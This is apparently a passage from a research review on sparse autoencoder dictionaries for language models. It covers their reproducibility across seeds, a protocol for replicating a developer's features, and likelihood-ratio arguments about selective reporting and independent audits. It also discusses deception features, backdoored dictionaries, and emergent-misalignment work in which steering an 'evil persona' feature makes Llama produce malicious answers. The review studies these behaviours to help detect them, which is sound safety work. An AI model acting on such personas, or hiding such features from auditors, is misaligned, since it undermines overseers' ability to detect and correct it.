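Song and colleagues show with artificial data that two dictionaries can both be accurate and still differ from each other. They generated activations from 80 known features, then trained dictionaries with 160. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched those from another run with an average of only 0.77. Because the dictionaries had more features than the data, each could represent the same true feature well in several ways, and different runs learned different ones.

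When dictionaries were too small, with 80 learned features for 800 true ones, the learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 with those from other runs. Real models probably contain many more features than any dictionary can hold, but a dictionary can still have too many features for a common subject and too few for a rare one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of another cause. Several features may lie in the same small region of activation space, and each run may divide that region up differently. Suppose two runs learn these features:

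| First run | Second run |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) |

No cosine exceeds 0.67, so the two runs have no features in common under the usual rule. But both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, sharing such a small subspace would be strong agreement about where the information is.

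In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. But these spaces had an effective dimension (a measure of how many dimensions the features use) of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable features. Agreement on a space this large is weak evidence about whether it contains any particular concept.

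Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 squeezed into a two-dimensional plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, and the squeezed ones in about a quarter of runs. This shows the mechanism can cause seed dependence, but they caution that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

### What raises or lowers agreement

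Width has a large effect, though not a simple one. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. At the other extreme, the researchers behind *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a dictionary with only 15 features on a 7B reasoning model and found that 93% matched across five seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for wider dictionaries were mixed:

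| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

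In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about wide dictionaries. They argue that models build their activations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries learn more of that set, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in their dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 features. If this holds generally, independently trained wide dictionaries share a core of common features and differ mostly in the rarer ones. But they tested embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search, so their figures may not apply to chat models.

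The training method also matters. With about 60 features active per token, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of features were unstable with L1, 3% with JumpReLU and 10% with TopK. But L1 left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for JumpReLU and 11% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more reproducible than TopK.

Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK among the most reproducible methods at an average cosine of about 0.80. Their result probably differs mainly because they tuned each method's settings for agreement between runs and measured the average cosine. Their L1 dictionaries contained many features that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average.

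Dictionaries agree more when they are trained on more text. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%, so more text alone is unlikely to eliminate them.

It is unclear how far the GPT-2 findings extend to the models that reviewers care about. Gerasimov and colleagues found both stable and unstable features in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but they tested the features' effects, labels and shared spaces on GPT-2. Even Gemma 2 2B is far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B or R1. Paulo and Belrose's result for Llama 3 8B suggests that agreement could be worse in larger models, although it also used wide dictionaries and a stricter rule.

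These experiments change only the seed, but a developer and an outsider will usually also choose different text, and often a different width or method. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different collections of text and found that any two shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Dictionaries trained on different text therefore do overlap, but a reviewer should expect many features of one to be missing from the other.

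### Dictionaries that start from the same seed

Agreement between two dictionaries means less if both started from the same random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between neighbouring layers in that suite, and Paulo and Belrose think those positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

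If feature 500 starts with the same direction in two dictionaries, training may leave it with similar directions in both. The match then reflects the shared starting point as well as the model. Anyone who uses the first Gemma Scope to show that a feature persists from layer to layer should repeat the test with different seeds. Reviewers can run part of this test without training anything by using the differently seeded copies in Gemma Scope 2.

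Dictionaries trained from the same starting point can be recognized because their matching features keep the same number. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained dictionaries for PaliGemma 2, a model that processes images and text, with a different seed and data order. In over 99.5% of cases, a feature's best match had the same number as before. With 16,384 features and unrelated starting weights, the numbers should agree by chance only about once in 16,384 cases. The two runs therefore probably started from the same dictionary, and the comparison mainly tests the effect of reordering the data.

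The same thing could happen by accident if two teams use the same software with its default seed. Before treating a match as independent confirmation, a reviewer should check whether the matched features also have the same numbers in both dictionaries.

### Similar directions can have different effects

Two features can have nearly the same direction and still fire on different tokens, in which case removing them would change the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output:

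$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature, $\delta'$ is the change from removing its match, and the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but is half as large, $\epsilon$ is 0.25.

Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. When Li shuffled the matches as a control, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

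The percentages may not apply to language models, but Li's cheaper check should be useful for them. It compares what the two features add to the activations at the layer itself:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

In this formula, $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the features' strengths across tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. Suppose $c = 0.95$ and $r = 1$. If the features fire on mostly the same tokens, with $\rho = 0.95$, the error is about 0.20 and the pair passes. If $\rho = 0.7$, the error is 0.67 and the pair fails, although the directions are just as close. This check misclassified fewer than 2% of Li's pairs.

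A feature can also recur without having the effect its label suggests. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a search for features that help Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 translate. In each model, 22 features appeared under four different combinations of prompt and language. When the researchers changed the strength of each feature, only one per model improved translation across the large majority of 23 language configurations. The experiment varied the languages, not the seed, but it is another reason to test effects directly.

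### What a match or a miss tells a reviewer

A reviewer who trains one new dictionary and cannot find the developer's feature has not refuted the developer. By Paulo and Belrose's strict count, most features in their Llama dictionary would be missing from a rerun with the same data and settings. The new dictionary may have split the concept among several features or represented it with different directions in the same space.

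Failing to find a feature the developer describes is stronger evidence against the developer's claim if the feature is said to fire often and strongly affect the model, since such features usually recur across dictionaries. The claim becomes doubtful if several comparable dictionaries all lack the feature and no small group of their features has the same effect.

An accident of one training run is unlikely to recur in another, so finding a feature again is evidence that it is not such an accident. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable across seeds, although many still received labels that scored well. Checking stability therefore revealed a failure that the label scores had not. A match should raise a reviewer's confidence more when false claims would rarely pass the same test.

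Both teams can still misunderstand a feature that appears in both dictionaries, particularly if they used the same labelling method. Simple features can also be easier to match than the complex ones a safety reviewer is likely to care about. *Towards Universality* (2024) paired features by the correlation between their activations. The best-matched pairs mostly responded to single tokens, while complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two dictionaries may both have a feature for a concept like deception, for example, but the two features may respond most strongly to different passages.

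### A replication protocol

There is no standard procedure for checking a developer's feature. The following one draws on the tests above and assumes that the reviewer has the model's weights and the feature's encoder and decoder:

1. Write down the claim and the conditions for passing before training anything. The claim should say when the feature fires and what happens when someone removes or raises it. Li, for example, set the limit of 0.25 before measuring the main results.
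2. Train at least five dictionaries from different seeds, matching the developer's layer, width, sparsity and method as closely as possible. Confirm that the starting weights differ. A feature that recurs in half of all runs would be missing from all five only about 3% of the time.
3. Find the nearest feature in each new dictionary. Report the encoder and decoder cosines themselves, not only whether they exceed 0.7, and compare the features' strengths on text that none of the dictionaries learned from.
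4. If no single feature matches, test whether a small group does. Choose the group on one set of text and test it on another.
5. Remove or steer with the original feature and each match, then compare the changes in the model's output. Do the same with shuffled pairs and with unrelated features that fire about as often.
6. Repeat the test with a dictionary trained on different text. New seeds reveal only whether the random start mattered, not whether the feature depends on the developer's choice of text.
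7. Report every run, including those in which the feature did not appear.

The fourth step needs a limit on the size of the group, because a dictionary with 131,072 features spans a 4,096-dimensional stream, so some combination of its features can reproduce any direction. Ten randomly chosen directions would capture only about 0.2% of a random direction's squared length, but the best ten from a large dictionary will capture more than that by chance. The reviewer should therefore put some random directions through the same selection for comparison.

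Matching a feature to a group of features may not support many more claims than matching it to a single one. Li tried combining up to eight features from the second dictionary, and also tried a weighted sum of all its features. Neither method let many more pairs pass than single matches did. In the setting with the most poor matches, 2,048 pairs had at least one cosine of 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of them passed with the weighted sum.

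Developers could do much of this work before publishing. Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs alongside the usual measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar recommendation. This would be especially useful for suites trained on private text, such as Qwen-Scope. Alibaba could release dictionaries trained from several seeds, or at least a reappearance rate for each feature, without disclosing the text.

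### Pooling features from several runs

Researchers can combine dictionaries from several runs into one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from multiple GPT-2 dictionaries, leaving out any whose cosine similarity with a feature already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each remaining feature recurred, initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

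The new dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Its automatic labels scored slightly higher (0.85 compared with 0.82), and it did slightly better on a test of whether single features could identify known concepts (0.67 compared with 0.66) but slightly worse on two other SAEBench tests. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough, so the method doesn't require 96 runs.

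The final training made some of the chosen features less reproducible again, which suggests unstable directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested pooling only on GPT-2, so its value for a model like Llama 3.3 70B is unknown.

Stable features are a good basis for claims that other people should be able to repeat, but they can't reliably show that a model lacks a concept. Selecting for reproducibility removes the features that appear in few runs, and these may include many rare concepts. A reviewer checking whether a concept is missing should therefore keep the features from every run. Two of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, with 32,768 features each and 42% in common, would together contain about 51,800 different features, 58% more than either one alone.

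## Does independent training make a finding stronger evidence?

Independent training makes a finding stronger evidence, mainly because it takes decisions away from a developer that may want a particular answer. If a developer can train several dictionaries and report only one, its report of finding no harmful feature is almost no evidence. A single search that an outsider planned in advance is stronger evidence, though still weak. Independent training does less to guard against mistakes that the developer and the outsider are both likely to make, such as those built into sparse autoencoders themselves. A developer can gain much of the same credibility without an outsider by committing to a plan in advance and publishing every run.

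### What an outsider changes

A developer could report that its dictionary contains no feature for deceiving the user even if the model has one. It might have trained several dictionaries and reported one that lacked the feature, which is easy when many features don't recur from one seed to the next. It might have found the feature and left it out of the published file. Or it might have chosen settings that made the feature unlikely to appear, such as a narrow dictionary. For example, Llama Scope's narrower dictionaries have no feature specific to Brexit, although a wider one does.

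Even an honest team will tend to get the answer it expected if it keeps adjusting its settings while a result looks wrong and stops when it looks right.

An outsider who trains a dictionary from the public weights makes all these choices again, and the developer has no say in them. But outsiders can be selective too. A research group that wants attention may prefer to find a deception feature and could keep training dictionaries until one appears.

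Other errors don't depend on who does the training. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfire's Llama dictionaries capture only a fraction of what the model computes. They attribute this partly to limited training data and partly to sparse autoencoders in general, which do not yet reconstruct activations completely. They don't know whether incomplete reconstruction is a fundamental problem, for example because some features are not simple directions, but they cite early evidence that it isn't just a matter of scale. If the method is at fault, another organisation's sparse autoencoder will probably have similar gaps. Feature absorption is also a shared problem, because training for sparsity encourages it whenever one concept is a special case of another.

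Separate teams can also use the same training text. Meta and EleutherAI both trained their dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on RedPajama v2, so neither set is likely to cover a topic that this corpus lacks. Their labels can share a flaw too. Two teams could both learn a deception feature and overlook it because each used a language model that described only the punctuation mark on which the feature fires.

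### A worked example

An invented example shows how much each of these problems matters. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model has a certain harmful feature. If the model has it, one training run finds it with probability 0.6. If the model doesn't have it, the run still appears to find it with probability 0.05, perhaps because of a misleading label.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the feature is absent. If the developer plans one search in advance and finds nothing, the ratio is

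$$\frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 2.4$$

A reviewer who initially thought presence and absence were equally likely should now put the probability of absence at $2.375/(1 + 2.375)$, or about 70%.

Now suppose the developer trains five dictionaries with different seeds and may report whichever it likes. It can report "not found" unless all five runs find the feature. If the feature is present and the runs are independent, all five find it with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$, so the developer can report a miss with probability $1 - 0.078 = 0.922$. If the feature is absent, the developer can almost certainly report a miss, since the chance of five false findings is only $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. The ratio falls to

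$$\frac{1 - 0.05^5}{1 - 0.6^5} \approx \frac{1}{0.922} \approx 1.08$$

The developer would have told the truth about the run it reported, but the reviewer would have learned almost nothing.

The full set of results could even support the opposite conclusion. If three of the five runs missed the feature and two found it, the ratio for absence is

$$\frac{0.95^3 \times 0.05^2}{0.4^3 \times 0.6^2} \approx 0.093$$

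Finding the feature in two of five runs favours its presence by about 11 to 1, because two false findings in five runs would be unusual. A developer that published only one of the three misses would report the feature as "not found" despite fairly strong evidence that it exists.

Next, suppose the developer and an outsider each plan one search, and both find nothing. If their errors are completely independent, the probabilities multiply:

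$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.95}{0.40 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.9025}{0.16} \approx 5.6$$

Complete independence is unlikely. Suppose half of the 0.4 miss rate comes from a blind spot that affects both dictionaries. With probability 0.2, neither can find the feature even though the model has it. With the remaining probability of 0.8, each dictionary misses it separately with some probability $q$. The total miss rate must still be 0.4, so

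$$0.2 + 0.8q = 0.4, \qquad q = 0.25$$

The probability that both miss a feature that is present is therefore $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$, and the ratio is

$$\frac{0.9025}{0.25} \approx 3.6$$

Further misses from dictionaries with this blind spot would never raise the ratio much above 4, however many people trained them.

| Report | Probability if absent | Probability if present | Likelihood ratio for absence | Probability of absence, starting from 50% |
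|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned search, not found | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 70% |
| "Not found", chosen from five runs | about 1 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 52% |
| Two independent searches, neither found it | 0.90 | 0.16 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Two searches with a common blind spot, neither found it | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 78% |

A developer could make all of these improvements without an outsider. The rise from 1.08 to 2.4 comes from settling the plan before seeing the results, which a developer can do too. The rise from 2.4 to 3.6 comes from a second run, which the developer could train with a new seed. The rise from 3.6 to 5.6 requires a dictionary without the blind spot, which probably means using different text or a different method. An outsider is more likely to make different choices, but one who copies the developer's recipe adds little more than a second run by the developer would.

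Hiring an outsider also doesn't solve the problem if the developer decides whether to publish the result. If a developer hires five independent auditors and publishes only one report of "not found", the strength of the evidence is back at 1.08.

The probabilities in the example are illustrative. A reviewer could estimate a real dictionary's miss rate by searching it for concepts that the model is known to represent and are about as rare as the harmful one. If the reviewer found nine out of ten, and the false-finding rate stayed at 0.05, a single miss would have a ratio of $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$. That is stronger evidence than two independent misses in the example, so improving and measuring a dictionary's ability to find concepts may be more useful than having a second organisation train one.

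### Why finding a feature is stronger evidence

With the same invented probabilities, finding the feature in one planned search has a likelihood ratio of $0.6/0.05 = 12$ in favour of presence. That is five times the ratio for absence after a miss. Even if someone trains five dictionaries and reports any success, the ratio is still about 4.4:

$$\frac{1 - 0.4^5}{1 - 0.95^5} \approx \frac{0.990}{0.226} \approx 4.4$$

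How much a second finding adds depends on whether the two teams' errors are independent. If they all are, two findings have a likelihood ratio of $0.36/0.0025 = 144$. But suppose half of the false findings come from a mistake that both teams make, such as the same misleading label. The probability that both teams report a nonexistent feature is then about 0.026, and the ratio is only about 14, compared with 12 for the first team's finding alone.

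An intervention can do much more. Suppose that changing the feature's strength has the predicted effect for 90% of real features but only 10% of false ones. One dictionary and a successful intervention would have a ratio of

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.1} = 108$$

A feature confirmed by intervention can rebut a claim that the model lacks it, whoever trained the dictionary. If a developer says its model cannot represent deceiving the user, and an outsider finds a direction that reliably and specifically produces that behaviour, the developer can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the outsider's dictionary explains less variance than its own. Anyone with the weights and the direction can repeat the intervention without training a dictionary.

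The refusal feature that He and colleagues at Alibaba found in Qwen3 illustrates this. To find candidates, they used one example, a request for help with hacking followed by a refusal, and looked for features that were active on the refusal. They then added the chosen feature's direction to the activations of Qwen3-4B at every token except the first. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the model's refusal rate changed as follows:

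| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| random feature | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| refusal feature | 95.0% | 51.6% |

The random-feature control shows that disturbing the activations did not by itself make the model refuse more. However, He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a set phrase such as "I'm sorry". An incoherent answer without such a phrase would count as compliance, which may explain why the random feature reduced refusals so much.

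This result is good evidence that Qwen3-4B has a direction that promotes refusal. The researchers work for the company that made the model, but that hardly weakens the evidence. The result is weaker evidence that the model uses this feature when it refuses a request without any intervention. Showing that would require removing the feature and checking whether ordinary refusals become less common.

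Failing to change the model's behaviour is weaker evidence than succeeding, because the reviewer may have steered badly. Supporting a claim that something is absent therefore takes several kinds of evidence, though one well-controlled intervention may be enough to refute it.

### The features Goodfire removed

Outsiders can also withhold features. McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and about 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Both figures include dead features, and Goodfire doesn't say how many of the removed features were harmful. Since dead features can make up a large share of a dictionary, they could account for most of the features removed from the 8B dictionary.

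McGrath and colleagues gave these figures in December 2024 for the dictionaries behind Goodfire's commercial service, and the downloadable files followed in January. Goodfire notes on the model cards for both the smaller dictionary, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, and the 70B dictionary that it removed toxic features before release. Neither card includes the percentages, so the files might not be missing exactly the same features as the online versions.

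If the 3.5% figure applies to the 70B file, Goodfire removed about 2,300 of the file's 65,536 features, probably by setting their directions to zero. A user could check by counting the all-zero directions, but nobody appears to have published such a count. If the count is far below 2,300, Goodfire may have disabled the features another way, or the file may differ from the online version.

Goodfire had understandable reasons for filtering out harmful features. According to McGrath and colleagues, most of them related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which came from the chat logs used for training. But Goodfire also lists dangerous content, explicit material and "malicious behaviors" among the categories it filtered, and a safety reviewer is likely to be looking for those features.

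In the invented example, suppose Goodfire's filter had removed nine out of ten features that appeared to match the harmful concept, whether or not they really did. A search of the public file would then find a real feature with probability 0.06 and a false one with probability 0.005. A miss would favor absence by a likelihood ratio of $0.995/0.94$, or about 1.06, which is even lower than when a developer picks from five runs. But a finding would still favor presence by a ratio of $0.06/0.005 = 12$. A reviewer can therefore use the public files to study harmful features that are still there, but shouldn't treat a missing feature as evidence that Llama lacks it.

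Goodfire says it evaluates safety researchers' requests for the removed features, so a reviewer needs its permission to run the most relevant search. Anyone who doesn't want to depend on Goodfire would have to train another dictionary on similar text.

### Goodfire's money and customers

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has invested in Goodfire. Goodfire announced the investment in April 2025 in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, which quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "our investment in Goodfire".

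Goodfire's connection to Anthropic began before the Series A. Menlo Ventures, which led that round, writes in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that Goodfire's first funding came partly from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs with Anthropic. Menlo adds that the Series A was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The announcement doesn't name Anthropic as an investor, but its list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have taken part. It also doesn't mention any change to Anthropic's earlier stake.

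Goodfire names neither Meta nor DeepSeek as an investor in either announcement, so it appears to be financially independent of the companies whose models it studied. However, Anthropic, which competes with both, is an investor. This is not evidence that Goodfire slanted its work on Llama or R1. The investment would matter more if Goodfire were assessing Claude, and readers of such an assessment would need to know about it.

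Goodfire's business is probably a more relevant interest. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can still make a profit, and it sold access to Ember, an online service that used its dictionaries. When it launched Ember, Goodfire reported that early users included the retailer Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It has since worked with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and in 2025 it announced plans for joint research with developers of frontier models. A company that sells interpretability has more reason to publish striking features and successful steering than searches that found nothing. It may also hesitate to embarrass a developer that could become a customer.

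Goodfire disclosed the flaw in its automatic grading of steered answers and the faulty R1 upload, which is some evidence that it doesn't report only good news. But it doesn't say how many dictionaries it trained before choosing the ones it released, so a reader can't tell whether a result came from one planned run or from the best of many.

Goodfire also shares methods with Anthropic, its investor. For its Llama dictionaries, Goodfire started from an April 2024 update by Anthropic's interpretability team when setting up the autoencoder's parameters. It also used Anthropic's model Claude to label features and score steering. If Anthropic and Goodfire both failed to find a feature, their failures would probably be less independent than those of two teams with different training methods and labelling models. The shared methods have little to do with the investment, since many unrelated teams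 borrow each other's methods.

### Two teams at one company

The two Alibaba suites for Qwen3 show the opposite combination. He and colleagues, who built one, belong to Alibaba's AI DATA team, and their lead researcher is also at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The separate Qwen team built the other, Qwen-Scope, which He and colleagues describe as concurrent work. The suites differ in their training text, the model versions they describe and the points they cover in each layer.

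These differences make it less likely that both suites miss the same features. If a feature were missing from both, that would be better evidence that the models lack it than if it were missing from two Qwen-Scope dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. The evidence would still be somewhat ambiguous, because one suite describes the base models and the other the tuned ones.

Qwen-Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct suite both come from teams at Alibaba, the company whose models they describe. If Alibaba wanted to hide an embarrassing feature, it could presumably tell both teams to withhold it, though there is no sign that it has done so. The Qwen3-Instruct suite is a developer release, and a reviewer should not count it as outside confirmation of Qwen-Scope.

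A reviewer therefore has to judge separately whether two dictionaries could contain the same technical error and whether one organisation controls what both teams publish.

### The case for independent access

The usual argument for outside testing is more about access than training. In 2024, outside auditors of leading closed models mostly had black-box access, which let them send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need white-box access (to weights, activations and gradients) and "outside-the-box" access (to code, data, documentation and internal test results).

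Testing a model on a finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. A developer that knows the test prompts could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors who examine the model's internals could in principle find evidence that a failure is unlikely for a whole class of inputs.

Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's views. An auditor with black-box access can only try examples and see whether the answers change with the user's politics. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell from the activations if the user is liberal or conservative. If it can't, the model is much less likely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. They mention sparse autoencoders as a recent attempt to extend this kind of study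 to large models. Finding no feature for the user's politics in a dictionary would be weaker evidence than the classifier's failure, because the dictionary reconstructs only part of the activation.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how badly this has worked in other industries. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's preferred ones. For a dictionary, the auditor would choose the layer, width and training text, and decide what counts as a match.

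To protect auditors' independence, they also recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and requiring people to wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, the five-auditor problem described earlier. Casper and colleagues note that US law already imposes similar conflict-of-interest rules on financial auditors. No comparable rules are known to apply to people who train dictionaries.

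Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception. White-box access to all of a company's models starts only at the third level, which they considered not yet feasible in January 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware already has white-box access to the released weights of Llama 3.3 70B or R1. This access is a large advantage of open-weight models, and community dictionaries use it.

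It still isn't an audit at the third level. Outsiders who download Llama don't get Meta's training logs, internal test results or unreleased versions, and can't interview its staff. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call portfolio blindness, where an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved model and overlooks a riskier one. Outsiders could train a flawless dictionary on a public checkpoint and still learn nothing about an internal version with fewer safeguards.

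Black-box access is also sometimes a better starting point than deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model deceives users should probably test its behaviour first, then use a dictionary to investigate what those tests can't settle.

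### Do records matter more than the trainer's identity?

One reply to the case for independence is that a reviewer should care less about who trained a dictionary than whether others can repeat the training. A university team that tries 20 sets of settings and reports one gives worse evidence than a developer that publishes its plan, its code and all 20 results, because readers can't tell how many runs the university team discarded.

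The existing dictionaries partly support this. Goodfire is outside Meta, but it hasn't published its token counts, its number of runs or a list of the features it removed. He and colleagues work for Alibaba, but they name their public corpus, say they held back 10% of it for testing, and list settings such as learning rate and batch size. Once they release their code and weights, outsiders will be able to check their work more thoroughly than Goodfire's. Brundage and colleagues also want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so they don't treat independence as a substitute for good records.

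The reply is right about most errors, but a second team that repeats a recipe exactly also repeats its blind spots. To learn about those, the team has to change the training text or the method. Some records cannot be checked because the training text is private, as with Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2. A developer can also hide a run by leaving it out of the record.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their third level of assurance to see detailed logs and an account of the company's computing use, with cryptographic proof of where the records came from. In principle, this would reveal that a developer had done five dictionary runs and reported only one, though a dictionary run might be hard to notice among a large AI company's other computing. They caution that audits at the two lower levels may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud.

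The trainer's identity therefore matters most when nobody can verify that the record is complete. With open-weight models, an outsider can avoid this problem by publishing a dated plan, training a new dictionary and reporting the result whatever it is, without relying on the developer's account. The outsider should also disclose funding, any features removed before release and the total number of runs, since readers have no more reason to trust an outsider than a developer on these points.

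A training record is useful only if it describes the file people use. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that someone may have tampered with a downloaded dictionary, so a reviewer needs to verify its origin. Legitimate changes can also cause confusion. Goodfire revised the repository for its 70B dictionary at least 36 times, and one revision renamed the main file. A reviewer should record the exact revision and the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so that others can confirm they are testing the same dictionary.

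## What have community dictionaries contributed to checks of model behaviour?

Community dictionaries have helped researchers trace some kinds of misbehaviour to particular features and then change the behaviour by changing those features. The clearest example comes from a study of models that became broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice. The dictionaries have so far added little to simpler methods of catching hidden misbehaviour, and features labelled "deception" have been poor indicators of whether a model is deceiving anyone.

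### Persona features in Llama and Qwen

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features and compared the features' average activity before and after harmful fine-tuning.

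They picked 1,000 candidate features whose activity had risen, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions.

Outsiders can't check this result on GPT-4o itself, but they can look for similar features in open models, as Andy Arditi and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They did the work in May 2025 on a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar project, so the two teams are less likely to agree because one copied the other. But Arditi and colleagues wrote up their results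 afterwards as a partial replication, so OpenAI's findings could have influenced which features they presented.

They trained their own dictionaries, with 131,072 features each, on a mixture of the Pile, the LMSYS chat logs and a small amount of harmful training data. They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and searched for the features behind the change:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same medical questions and recorded the average activation just before each response.
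2. They subtracted one average from the other to get the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the model.
3. They ranked the features by cosine similarity with that direction and kept the top 200.
4. Claude labelled these features and rated their relevance to misalignment. The researchers also measured how far steering with each one changed the model's answers to 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.
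5. They inspected the results and chose ten features from one layer of each model.

The ten Llama features included ones for "uncensored" chatbot personas, manipulation and scams. The Qwen features included ones for sarcasm and fictional villains. When the researchers increased an "evil persona" feature in Llama and prompted the model with an offer to grant it a wish, it generated a wish for a nuclear meltdown. Setting all ten features to zero in a fine-tuned model made misaligned answers significantly less common but did not eliminate them. The answers remained coherent.

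| OpenAI's finding on GPT-4o | Result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|
| Features for misaligned characters strengthen after harmful fine-tuning | reproduced |
| Raising such a feature causes misaligned answers | reproduced for selected features |
| Suppressing such features reduces misalignment | partly reproduced, with ten features at once |
| One "toxic persona" feature has especially strong control | no single equivalent reported |
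| The same features strengthen after many kinds of harmful training | not tested, since only medical advice was used |
| A feature's activity separates misaligned models from aligned ones | doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because many of the same features also strengthened in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually less. This surprised Arditi and colleagues, who suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat models suppress these features so strongly that any fine-tuning strengthens them a little. Someone who sees a villain feature strengthen after fine-tuning should therefore check how much it strengthens after harmless fine-tuning before treating the change as a warning.

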